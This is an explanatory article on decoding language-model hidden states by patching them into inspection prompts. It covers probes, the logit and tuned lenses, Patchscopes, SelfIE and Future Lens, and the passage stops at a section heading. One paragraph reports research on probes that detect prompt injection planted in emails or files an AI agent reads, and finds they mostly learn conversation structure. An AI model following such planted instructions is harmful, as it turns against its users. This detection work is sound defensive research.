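# Decoding a language model's hidden states by patching them into inspection prompts

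## What is a hidden state, and how were hidden states read before?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that this item comes next. Along the way, the network produces many intermediate vectors (long lists of numbers) called hidden states. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, want to know what a given hidden state contains. For example, they might ask whether it already encodes which Diana a sentence is about, or whether it marks a request as harmful before the model has begun its reply. In 2023 and 2024, several groups developed a way to investigate such questions with little or no training. They copied a hidden state from one run of the model into a second run, on a prompt worded to lead the model to describe what the vector contains. Future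 Lens, Patchscopes and SelfIE were early versions of this method.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The network first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or short runs of characters. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), an explainer from Google, follows the prompt "United Kingdom" through a model. Each token's first hidden state is its embedding, a vector from a learned table. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. After the last layer, the network uses the state at the end of the prompt to choose the next token, which is "is" in Google's example. It adds this token to the text and repeats the process to produce sentences.

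Each token has one hidden state per layer, usually written $h_i^{\ell}$, where $i$ is the token's position and $\ell$ is the layer. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), follows Meta's LLaMA design and has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each state. A twenty-token prompt therefore produces 640 hidden states, not counting the embeddings, or about 2.6 million numbers.

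Every layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention moves information from one token to another through several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of transformed versions of their states, and adds the result to the state at that position. The MLP block, a small neural network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies by another matrix. Because attention doesn't use later positions, only the last position has access to the whole prompt. In "United Kingdom", for example, the state for "Kingdom" can contain information from both words, but the state for "United" can't contain any from "Kingdom".

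Both parts add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed the name "residual stream" for the running sum that results. With $a_i^k$ for what attention adds at position $i$ in layer $k$, and $m_i^k$ for what the MLP block adds,

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_i^{k} + m_i^{k}\right).$$

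A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one position after one layer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition that, in the standard design, this stream is the only channel through which the parts of the network communicate across layers and positions. Anything an early layer computes and a late layer uses must therefore pass through the stream, which makes it an attractive place to look.

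Nobody can interpret such a vector by inspecting its entries. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, the model would behave exactly as before, so the 817th number in the list need not mean anything by itself. Information from many sources also overlaps in the same few thousand numbers. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a fifty-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have had the chance to write into the stream. Some information lasts for the rest of the computation, while later layers appear to delete some of it.

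### Normalisation and the final step

Each attention and MLP block normalises its input before doing anything else with it. A common form of normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Another form subtracts the mean first. In both cases, doubling every number in the hidden state leaves the normalised copy almost unchanged. The block's output therefore depends mainly on the vector's direction and hardly at all on its length, or norm, which matters to anyone moving a hidden state from one place to another.

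The block then adds this output to the original, unnormalised stream, where length does matter. Suppose a block produces an update of length 5, at right angles to the incoming state. This update turns a state of length 10 by about 27 degrees, but a state of length 100 by only about 3. Later layers therefore change the direction of a long vector less, so the size of an inserted vector can determine whether patching works.

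After the last layer the network has to get from a vector back to words. It normalises the final state at the last position, $h_n^{L}$, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every item in the vocabulary (about 50,000 rows in GPT-2, over 250,000 in the multilingual model BLOOM). The result is one score, or logit, per item. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, turns these into probabilities:

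$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_n^{L})\right).$$

The model has a built-in way to decode only its final hidden state. Older tools provide different ways to decode the states from earlier layers.

### Probes

The oldest of these methods is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea back to 2015 work on word vectors. To find out whether a model represents parts of speech, for instance, researchers run it on sentences in which annotators have labeled each word as a noun, verb and so on. They record each word's hidden state at some layer and train a classifier to predict the label from the state. If the classifier does well on words that weren't in its training data, the state evidently carries information about parts of speech.

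It is less clear how much we can learn about the model from a probe's accuracy. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks what to compare that score with, since classifiers do surprisingly well even on the states of a randomised network. A powerful probe may also memorise its training examples. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can get right only by memorising, and subtract that score from the original. The difference tends to be larger for linear probes than for more complex ones. A deeper worry is that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so even an excellent probe shows only that the state correlates with the property, and the model may not use the property.

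Probes remain in use despite these problems, and they need little extra computation because the model computes the hidden states anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind uses them to detect misuse of its Gemini models, though existing designs failed when inputs went from short to long and new ones had to be developed. It also remains hard to tell what a probe has actually learned to detect. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examined probes meant to detect instructions an attacker has planted in the emails or files an AI agent reads. Kale and Vishwanath first built a classifier from seven numbers that describe only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. Without any access to the model's states, it scored between 0.91 and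 0.98 on the standard test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then tested real probes on six open models at the same points in the same conversations, with the planted text removed. In the median model, the probe still flagged 80% of cases. Adding such harmless cases to the training data reduced this to 17%, but that fix requires someone to anticipate the confusion and collect examples of it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found a similar problem in probes for harmful requests, which flagged between 29% and 42% of the benign prompts that merely sounded harmful in a new set.

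The more basic limitation here is that a probe predicts only the kind of label it was trained on. A part-of-speech probe, for example, outputs a part of speech whatever else the hidden state may contain.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens doesn't require labels. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, took hidden states from the middle layers of GPT-2 and applied the model's final output step to them, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a list of likely next tokens for each layer. In one example, the input ended mid-word, after "GPT-3, an aut". Partway through the network the top candidate was "oreceptor", which completes a real word but the wrong one, and in later layers it was "oregressive". The top candidates were often close to the final answer long before the last layer.

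Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show what the shortcut amounts to. Since every layer adds to the stream, the final state equals the state at layer $\ell$ plus the sum of all later updates. The model's scores are therefore

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\left(h^{\ell} + \text{later updates}\right),$$

and the logit lens sets the later updates to zero. Whether this is harmless depends on the model. On GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and on a small model from Meta's OPT family, its top candidate in more than half of the layers was often just the input token again. It also had a consistent lean towards some vocabulary items over others. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the same average for the model's real output.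 On GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, against 0.0068 bits between the outputs of a small and a large model of one family.

Their own repair, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction for each layer. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a vector $b_\ell$ (a transformation of this kind is called affine) before applying the model's final step:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h^{\ell}) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\left(A_\ell h^{\ell} + b_\ell\right).$$

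Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the prediction from layer $\ell$ match the model's own final prediction as closely as possible, so it needs text but no annotation. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of roughly 262,000 tokens each. Given an excerpt from the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the tuned lens produced sensible guesses in layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B where the logit lens produced none. Its bias was also much lower than the logit lens's. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, with little loss.

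The architecture does not guarantee that a vector decoded with the unembedding matrix means the same thing at a middle layer as at the final layer. People usually justify both lenses by pointing out that the stream is additive, so all layers share one coordinate system, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that this proves less than people tend to assume. Changing the state at one layer also changes every later update, and normalisation and the MLP blocks make those changes non-linear. The evidence that the lenses work therefore has to come from their results, as it does for any method that moves a vector to a place where it did not arise.

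Even a perfect lens of this type would only give the likely next token at each layer, which is the tuned lens's explicit training target. If the state for "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" encodes the identity of a particular woman, but the next token will be a comma, the lens will tend to output the comma.

### Activation patching

Probes and lenses don't show whether the model uses the information they find. Activation patching, the standard tool for testing this, replaces a hidden state in one run with a state saved from another. For example, we can run the model on "The capital of France is" and save the hidden state of "France" at layer 10. We then run it on "The capital of Italy is", replace the layer-10 state of "Italy" with the saved one, and let the remaining layers proceed. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the state at that position and layer affects the output and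 carries enough information about France to change the answer. If nothing changes, the model either stored the relevant information elsewhere or had already passed it on to later tokens. Repeating the test over all layers and positions shows where the information is.

In one variant, causal tracing, the second run uses the same prompt with random noise added, and the experimenter looks for states that restore the right answer when copied in from the undisturbed run. In another, researchers overwrite a state with zeros and see what the model can no longer do.

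Patching is useful because it shows which hidden states causally affect the model's output. It locates information, but the experimenter has to infer what that information is from the choice of prompts. In the example above, we learn that the state stands for France in whatever respect matters for capitals, because we set up the contrast that way.

### The gap

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes the limitations of these tools. Probes need classes fixed in advance, so they don't work well when there are very many possible answers or when nobody knows them all beforehand. The lenses are much less accurate in early layers, which is a serious limitation because, according to Hussein and colleagues, models work out much of what a name refers to in the lower half of the network. All of the tools return a class, a few tokens or a change in the output, whereas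 a description in ordinary language would be more useful.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues consider it short-sighted to use patching only to locate information. They kept the copying step but changed the second prompt, because language models are good at producing text and their layers can already process hidden states. If the second prompt asks for a description, the model's continuation can serve as the readout. This requires no list of labels and, in the simplest version, no training.

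## How does decoding by patching work, and how does it generalise the logit lens?

Decoding a hidden state by patching takes one run of the model on the text under study (the source prompt) and a second run on a text written to draw out the state's content (the inspection prompt). Ghandeharioun and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a source prompt that begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret". To find out what the state for "It" contains, they proceed as follows:

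1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the hidden state of "It" after the layer of interest, in this case the fourth.
2. Transform the saved vector if necessary, for example by rescaling it.
3. Run the model on the inspection prompt, "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", up to a chosen layer, the target layer.
4. Overwrite the state of the placeholder, "?", with the saved vector.
5. Let the remaining layers finish, and take the next token from the model's output.
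6. For a longer readout, add that token to the text and repeat, keeping the saved vector in place on every pass.

In the example, the model generates "Patchscopes". Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that within four layers, the state for "It" contains enough information from the preceding words to represent what the pronoun refers to.

Each example in the inspection prompt is a random word, an arrow and the same word again. Language models tend to continue patterns, so if an ordinary word replaced the question mark, the model would tend to repeat it. The examples therefore set the task, and the inserted vector supplies what to repeat. Other prompts set other tasks, such as describing X ("Tell me facts about X") or giving a single attribute of it ("The capital of X is").

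Step 4 changes only one vector in the run, so its content has to reach the output through the layers above. If the placeholder is the last token of the prompt, those layers turn the inserted vector directly into a next-token prediction. If other tokens follow the placeholder, attention heads in those layers have to carry the information to the later positions. Readouts longer than one token always rely on this attention, because each generated token adds a new position after the placeholder. The new positions can also attend to the placeholder's states below the target layer, which the patch doesn't change. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the resulting interference placeholder contamination.

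### The notation

The Patchscopes framework describes every such experiment with two lists of settings. The source is $(S, i, \mathcal{M}, \ell)$: a prompt $S$, a token position $i$, a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a layer $\ell$. Together these pick out one hidden state, $h_i^{\ell}$. The target is $(T, i^*, f, \mathcal{M}^*, \ell^*)$: an inspection prompt $T$, the placeholder's position $i^*$, a mapping function $f$, the model $\mathcal{M}^*$ that processes the inspection prompt, and the target layer $\ell^*$. If $\bar{h}$ stands for the states in the second run, the patch is

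$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}).$$

Usually $\mathcal{M}^*$ and $\mathcal{M}$ are the same model and $f$ is the identity function, which leaves the vector unchanged. If the models differ, $f$ may also have to change the vector's length, since one model's states might have 4,096 numbers and the other's 5,120.

Researchers can also train the mapping function. AE Studio, for instance, uses $f(h) = \alpha h + b$, with one learned number $\alpha$ and one learned vector $b$. For a model with 4,096 numbers per state, this function has 4,097 parameters, while a full affine map, which replaces $\alpha$ with a matrix, has almost 17 million.

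### The lenses as special cases

Suppose the target layer is the model's last, $\ell^* = L$, and the placeholder is the last token of the inspection prompt. Only the model's final output step is then left to run, so the next-token probabilities are

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\left(f(h_i^{\ell})\right)\right).$$

If $f$ is the identity, this is exactly the logit lens. If $f(h) = A_\ell h + b_\ell$, it is the tuned lens.

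The inspection prompt $T$ doesn't appear in this formula because, with no attention after the last layer, the words before the placeholder can't affect the result. For the same reason, the lenses give only one token. To produce a second, the model would process the prompt again with the first token added, and attention at the new position would read only states from below the last layer, none of which contains the inserted vector.

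Lowering the target layer removes both restrictions. One small step in this direction dates from 2021, when nostalgebraist extended the logit lens to models on which it had failed. Belrose and colleagues write this version as

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\left(h^{\ell} + F_L(h^{\ell})\right),$$

where $F_L$ is the update that the last layer computes. In the Patchscopes notation, the state goes in just before the last layer, and that one layer runs. Belrose and colleagues found the extension only partly successful on GPT-Neo. Setting $\ell^* = \ell$ goes all the way: the vector enters the second run at the layer where it left the first, and the model carries out all the computation that the logit lens skips. It now carries it out among the tokens of the inspection prompt, though, so the choice of prompt matters.

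In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used this setting to test whether a single state contains information about several upcoming tokens. They took the state of the last token in texts such as "Madison Square Garden is located in" and inserted it at the last token of an unrelated phrase, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". If the model then continued with "New York City", the state must have contained information about those tokens. They also replaced the phrase with a prompt made of trained vectors.

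The notation covers several methods that researchers developed for other purposes. In all of the following, $\mathcal{M}^*$ and $\mathcal{M}$ are the same model.

| Method | Inspection prompt $T$ | Mapping function $f$ | Target layer $\ell^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Makes no difference | Identity | Last |
| Tuned lens | Makes no difference | Learned affine map | Last |
| Token identity prompt | Examples of repeated tokens | Identity | Same as source |
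| Future Lens, fixed prompt | A general phrase | Identity | Same as source |
| Future Lens, learned prompt | Trained vectors | Identity | Same as source |
| Causal tracing | Source prompt with random noise added | Identity | Same as source |
| Attention knockout | Source prompt | Replaces the vector with zeros | Several |

The entries for Future Lens differ from those of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who list it with a linear mapping function. Pal and colleagues did train linear models, but those predict the later tokens without patching. In their patching experiments, they insert the vector unchanged.

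Attention knockout, a variant of activation patching, fits the scheme only loosely, because its function returns zeros for every input and so carries nothing over from the source run. Probes don't fit, because they pass the hidden state to a classifier outside the model.

Writing old methods as lists of settings is useful because it reveals combinations that nobody had tried, above all an inspection prompt unrelated to the source text, used with a target layer low enough for that prompt to have an effect. Ghandeharioun and colleagues themselves say that this reformulation is not a contribution in itself.

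### A worked example with invented numbers

Skipping a model's remaining layers and running them can give different words, as a small invented model shows. Its hidden states have two numbers, $(x, y)$, and its vocabulary has three words. The unembedding matrix scores "city" as $x$, "Paris" as $y$ and "river" as $0.7x + 0.7y$. The example omits normalisation, which would divide the three scores by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

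Let the saved state be $(3, 1)$, with one layer left. That layer's attention block adds a vector that depends on the other tokens in the prompt. Its MLP block has a single neuron, which takes a state $(x, y)$ and outputs $x - y$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The block adds this output times $(-1, 2)$ to the state.

The logit lens skips the layer and scores $(3, 1)$ directly, so "city" scores highest. If the layer instead runs inside inspection prompt A, where attention adds nothing, the neuron outputs 2 and the MLP block adds $(-2, 4)$. The state becomes $(1, 5)$, and "Paris" scores highest. In inspection prompt B, attention adds $(0, 2)$ before the MLP block acts, so the state becomes $(3, 3)$, the neuron outputs 0, and "river" scores highest.

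| Treatment of the state $(3, 1)$ | Final state | "city" | "Paris" | "river" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the layer (logit lens) | $(3, 1)$ | **3** | 1 | 2.8 |
| Run the layer in prompt A | $(1, 5)$ | 1 | **5** | 4.2 |
| Run the layer in prompt B | $(3, 3)$ | 3 | 3 | **4.2** |

A tuned lens could repair the first row. The matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns $(3, 1)$ into $(1, 5)$, exactly as the layer does in prompt A. But it does so only for states that activate the neuron. For the state $(1, 3)$ the neuron outputs 0, the layer changes nothing, and the model's answer is "Paris". The matrix turns the same state into $(3, -1)$ and gives "city". No single affine map can match a layer that behaves in one way for some inputs and in another way for others, so a trained lens has to compromise. Running the layer itself requires no compromise, at the price of a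 result that depends on the prompt.

### SelfIE

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar procedure, *SelfIE*, based on summarisation. Chat models can summarise a passage on request, so Chen and colleagues kept the request but replaced the passage with a hidden state. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat. In their standard prompt, the user's message is a placeholder repeated five times, and the model's reply already begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:", so the model has to continue with a summary. On every pass, they insert the same saved vector, unchanged, at all five placeholder positions at layer 3.

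In the Patchscopes notation, SelfIE is a prompt $T$ of this type where $f$ is the identity, $\mathcal{M}^* = \mathcal{M}$, $\ell^* = 3$ and $i^*$ takes five values instead of one. SelfIE's own equations use asterisks for the source rather than the target, so $h_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$ is the state under study, and it enters the second run at layer $k$ and position $s$.

The fixed target layer is a significant difference from Future Lens, because a state from layer 40 enters at layer 3 and then passes through layers 4 to 40 a second time. This can only produce sensible output if a vector means roughly the same thing at different depths. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that it does, based on the additive residual stream, which is also the usual justification for the lenses.

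The original logit lens post, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* from 2020, gives a similar reason and adds one about training. Developers usually train these models with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which encourages a model to spread a computation over many layers in small steps. The post also explains that the idea could fail if a model performed the same computation as GPT-2 but rotated its vectors at every layer, because the final step could not decode a state from the middle. SelfIE would fail on such a model too, but inserting a state at the layer it came from, as Future Lens does, avoids the problem.

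The founding methods appeared close together, after the logit lens post of 2020. Guy Dar's essay *Speaking probes: Self-interpreting models* came out in 2023, followed by *Future Lens* in November 2023, *Patchscopes* in January 2024 and *SelfIE* in March 2024. *SelfIE* describes *Patchscopes* as concurrent work. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe *Future Lens* in much the same way, and claim only to be the first, as far as they know, to use patching for decoding in a configurable and expressive way. The claim is careful, since the title of Dar's essay already refers to models that interpret themselves.

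More recent work has moved towards training models to do the decoding. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, from December 2025, presents models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about vectors taken from another model. This work still builds on the untrained procedure, which is the simplest form of the method.

### The next-token experiment

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the method on the task the logit lens was made for. They took the last token's hidden state at an intermediate layer and tried to recover the token the model would eventually predict. If this works at an early layer, the state already carries the information needed for the prediction by that layer.

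The experiments used four open models: Llama 2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Pythia 12B. The texts were 12,000 random samples from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The tuned lens was fitted on 10,000 of them, and the methods were evaluated on the other 2,000. Each text was cut off at a random length to vary the position of the hidden state.

The patching method used the token identity prompt, the series of repeated tokens from the "It" example, with one to ten randomly chosen tokens. It inserted each state at the layer it came from, without transforming it. The baselines were the logit lens and a version of the tuned lens.

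The experiment measured precision@1 and surprisal. Precision@1 is the share of texts for which the method's most likely token is also the model's most likely token. Surprisal is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model's final output gives to the method's most likely token. If that probability is 0.25, the surprisal is about 1.4 (in natural logarithms), and if it is 0.001, the surprisal is about 6.9. A plausible wrong guess therefore has a much lower surprisal than an absurd one. Both measures compare the method with the model's own output, whether or not the model predicted the text correctly.

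From layer 10 upward, the token identity prompt did better than both lenses on all four models. Below layer 10, it did about as well as the logit lens and slightly worse than the tuned lens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues expected all three methods to do badly in these early layers, where the model is still combining the tokens of the input.

They report an advantage of "up to 98%" in layers 18 to 22, but don't name the baseline or say whether the figure refers to precision or surprisal, or whether it is a relative or absolute difference. A difference of 98 percentage points in precision is hard to believe, since one method would have to agree with the model almost always and another almost never. A relative gain of 98% in precision would mean that the token identity prompt matched the model's prediction nearly twice as often as some baseline. That is the largest gain, not a typical one, and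 it doesn't show how often the prompt matched the model's prediction.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted their tuned lens as a linear regression that predicts the final hidden state from the intermediate one, whereas Belrose and colleagues trained theirs to match the model's output probabilities. The regression used one pair of states from each of the 10,000 texts. In GPT-J, where a state has 4,096 numbers, the regression has 4,097 coefficients for every number it predicts, so there were fewer than 2.5 observations per coefficient. With so little data, a regression is likely to overfit. The experiment gives good evidence that the token identity prompt beats the logit lens from layer 10 upward, but a tuned lens trained as Belrose and colleagues intended might have come closer to the prompt's performance.

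The methods also differ in how much computation they use. At layer 10 of GPT-J's 28 layers, the patching method still runs 18 layers of the model, while the lenses run none. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this difference. The comparison is still fair, because patching is designed to use those layers, but the extra layers alone might account for the gain.

In a test on Llama 2 13B, Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted the state into a prompt that had only padding and a single token, at the position the state had held in its original text. The remaining layers ran as before, but this prompt did worse overall than the one with repeated tokens, which suggests that the remaining layers alone don't explain that prompt's better results. The choice of tokens seemed to matter much less, because five randomly generated series gave similar results, especially in the upper layers.

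Ghandeharioun and colleagues infer that in most cases the hidden states in early layers carry the information for the prediction regardless of their context. "Early" is a loose description, because the method had no advantage before layer 10, which is more than a third of the way through GPT-J.

They then repeated the experiment across models, patching hidden states from a smaller Vicuna or Pythia model into a larger one of the same family. Since the two models don't share a representation, they fitted affine maps between their layers. Precision@1 reached 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia at the best combinations of layers, and inserting the state at an early layer of the larger model worked best. A larger model can thus decode a smaller one's states, but the method is no longer training-free because the mapping is learned.

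### What the design guarantees

Tokens in the second run cannot attend to the source prompt, so whatever the model generates must come from the patched vector, the inspection prompt or what the model learned in training. In the example with "It", neither the pronoun nor the inspection prompt mentions Patchscopes, so the name must have come from the vector.

The readout can include information that the vector didn't contain, because the remaining layers can add knowledge. If researchers insert the state for "France" into "The capital of X is" and the model generates "Paris", the state may already have contained the capital, or it may have identified only the country, with a later layer supplying the rest. In the worked example, the saved state favoured "city", and the last layer's weights turned this into "Paris". Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the rest of the computation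 can decode the information from the vector, which is weaker than claiming that the vector stores it.

A failed readout is also hard to interpret. Pal and colleagues point out that when a fixed prompt doesn't bring out some information, the state may still contain it in a less prominent form, so they went on to train prompts.

A fluent readout may reflect little of what the vector encodes. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, a 2026 paper on small trained mapping functions, describes the untrained procedure as working, but unpredictably, with some explanations that sound sensible but are entirely made up.

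## How much of the coming text can be read from one hidden state?

The next-token experiment in the previous section used patching to recover only the token that a model predicts directly from a hidden state. In *Future Lens*, Pal and colleagues asked whether a single state also contains information about the tokens after that one. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". It predicts "New" from the state of "in", but that state doesn't have to contain anything about "York" or "City", because the model computes states for "New" and "York" before predicting the tokens that follow them.

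### Four ways of reading ahead

Let $T$ be the position of "in" and $N$ the number of tokens to skip, so that $N=0$ is "New", $N=1$ is "York" and $N=2$ is "City". When GPT-J runs normally, its probabilities for these tokens are $y_{T+N}$. Each of the four methods is meant to reproduce $y_{T+N}$ from the state $h_T^{\ell}$ of one layer.

Two of them train linear maps. The direct vocabulary map turns $h_T^{\ell}$ into a score for each of GPT-J's 50,400 vocabulary items. The hidden-state map predicts the final-layer state of a later token, which GPT-J's own output step then decodes. To read "York", it has to predict the state that "New" will have after the last layer:

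$$f(h_T^{\ell}) \approx h_{T+1}^{L}.$$

This is in effect a tuned lens for a later position. Pal and colleagues trained a separate map of each type for every layer and every distance ahead.

The other two methods use patching. The fixed-prompt method is the transplant into a general phrase from the previous section, and Pal and colleagues tried four such phrases. To test for "York", they appended the true next token, "New", to the phrase. If the phrase has tokens $c_1,\dots,c_M$ and $G$ is the model, the patched run gives

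$$\hat{y}_{M+N} = G\left([c_1,\dots,c_M,x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+N}]\right)\ \text{ with }\ \bar{h}_M^{\ell} \leftarrow h_T^{\ell},$$

where $x_{T+1}$ is "New", $x_{T+2}$ is "York" and so on.

The learned-prompt method replaces the phrase with ten trained vectors, often called a soft prompt, which needn't correspond to any words. GPT-J's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the ten vectors, separately for each layer, to minimise

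$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\hat{y}_{M+N};\,y_{T+N}\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p;q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. Suppose GPT-J normally gives "York" a probability of 0.9 and "Jersey" 0.1. If the patched run gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.51. If it gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04. Training at $N=1$ worked best. The resulting prompts also did well at other distances, whereas prompts trained at other distances did badly at $N=1$.

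### Results on GPT-J

The texts came from the Pile, GPT-J's training data. Pal and colleagues trained the linear maps on 100,000 token positions and the learned prompts on 10,000 of those. They tested on another 1,000 positions, with an average of 535 preceding tokens. GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly at all of these positions. Such text is presumably more predictable than average, so accuracy on an unselected sample would probably be lower.

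The table gives each method's best accuracy over all layers, in percent, with its best surprisal in brackets. Accuracy is precision@1, as in the next-token experiment.

| Method | $N=0$ ("New") | $N=1$ ("York") | $N=2$ ("City") | $N=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 97.0 (0.6) | **48.4** (4.5) | 43.7 (4.4) | 46.9 (3.9) |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 (0.6) | 20.8 (8.8) | 30.0 (6.5) | 36.5 (5.7) |
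| Map to later state | 98.0 (0.8) | 29.2 (14.1) | 19.0 (13.2) | 15.8 (13.1) |
| Map to vocabulary | 85.7 (0.9) | 27.5 (15.3) | 19.4 (14.4) | 14.7 (14.2) |

At $N=1$, Pal and colleagues also tested a bigram model, which predicts a token from the one before it using counts from 900,000 documents. It scored 20.1%, less than half the accuracy of the learned prompt.

Accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer. The learned prompt predicted later tokens most accurately from states in the middle of the network, at layer 14 of 28 for $N=1$. This makes sense if the last layers specialise in the immediate prediction and overwrite some of the state's information about later text.

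The two rows for prompts aren't directly comparable with the two rows for linear maps, because the prompt methods receive the true intermediate tokens and the maps receive only the state. The fixed prompt's accuracy rises with distance, from 20.8% to 36.5%, while the maps' accuracy falls. The rise probably comes from the revealed tokens, since a state is unlikely to contain more about the fourth token than about the second. At $N=3$ the model receives three true tokens of the continuation, and would probably often guess the fourth without the inserted state. Running the same prompts with the same revealed tokens but no inserted state would test this, but the only baselines were the bigram model, at $N=1$, and the linear maps.

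The $N=1$ column is therefore the most informative, and the maps may be the cleanest evidence in it. Using only the hidden state, they beat the bigram model by 7 to 9 percentage points. But their wrong predictions were poor. An average surprisal of 14 means that GPT-J assigned almost no probability to many of the tokens they predicted.

### Why the learned prompt does better than the fixed one

At $N=1$, the fixed prompts did about as well as counting word pairs, while the learned prompts scored more than twice as high using the same states. From the fixed prompts alone, Pal and colleagues might have concluded that GPT-J's states contain almost no information about the second token.

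Results from the learned prompt may instead overstate what the state contains. The prompt's ten vectors contain 40,960 numbers, trained to make the output match GPT-J's whether or not the information comes from the state. They could, for example, make the model treat the appended "New" as part of ordinary running text, which would improve its guesses even if the inserted state were useless. But the same vectors serve every test position at a given layer, so anything specific to one text, such as the answer for Madison Square Garden, has to come from the inserted state or the revealed tokens. Accuracy also varied a lot between layers, even though each layer had its own trained prompt and the same revealed tokens, which suggests that the state contributes a good deal. The 48.4% is still best read as the joint performance of the state, the prompt and one revealed token, and the share due to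 the state alone is unknown.

### Where the readouts are most accurate

At $N=1$, the learned prompt's accuracy rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 57% between 30% and 60%, 77% between 60% and 90%, and 95% above 90%. Pal and colleagues suggest trusting the readouts when the model is confident. This is reasonable, but the results also mean that the method works best on text whose continuation is easy to guess anyway.

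They also broke down the layer 14 results by the type of the last token before the prediction. The categories overlap, and all figures are percentages.

| Last token | Share of test set | Map to vocabulary | Map to later state | Fixed prompt | Learned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, no space before | 12 | 21.7 | 25.2 | 9.2 | 32.5 |
| Lowercase, space before | 42 | 26.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 51.9 |
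| Uppercase, no space before | 2.4 | 29.2 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| Uppercase, space before | 1.9 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 10.5 | 31.6 |
| Under 4 characters | 57.8 | 26.5 | 24.9 | 21.8 | 46.9 |
| 4 characters or more | 42.2 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 18.0 | 52.1 |
| Punctuation | 15.7 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 16.6 | 47.8 |
| Number | 2.4 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 20.8 | 33.3 |

The learned prompt's advantage over the linear maps is largest after longer tokens and after lowercase tokens that begin a new word. Pal and colleagues infer that a linear map can't easily extract information about how to complete long words, but that GPT-J's own later layers can. They also write that the learned prompt beats the linear maps in every category. Their table shows an exception for uppercase tokens without a space, but that category has only about 24 test cases, so the exception matters little.

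The effect doesn't seem to come mostly from names, even though a name like "New York City" is practically one unit. On names of several tokens, the learned prompt scored 44%, 42% and 37% at the three later distances, slightly less than on the test set as a whole.

Pal and colleagues turned the learned prompts into a visualisation, also called Future Lens, which shows a four-token readout for every token and layer of a text. For "Marty McFly from", the early layers at "from" give places such as Australia, as if the sentence were about where someone comes from. Film-related words appear from around layer 6, and at layer 25 the readout is "Back to the Future". At "Marty", some layers give the surname "McDonough", which is plausible because "McFly" hasn't appeared yet. In many middle layers, the readout at "Fly" is "movie Marty McFly", which repeats the name the model has just processed instead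 of predicting the coming text.

### Other models and longer distances

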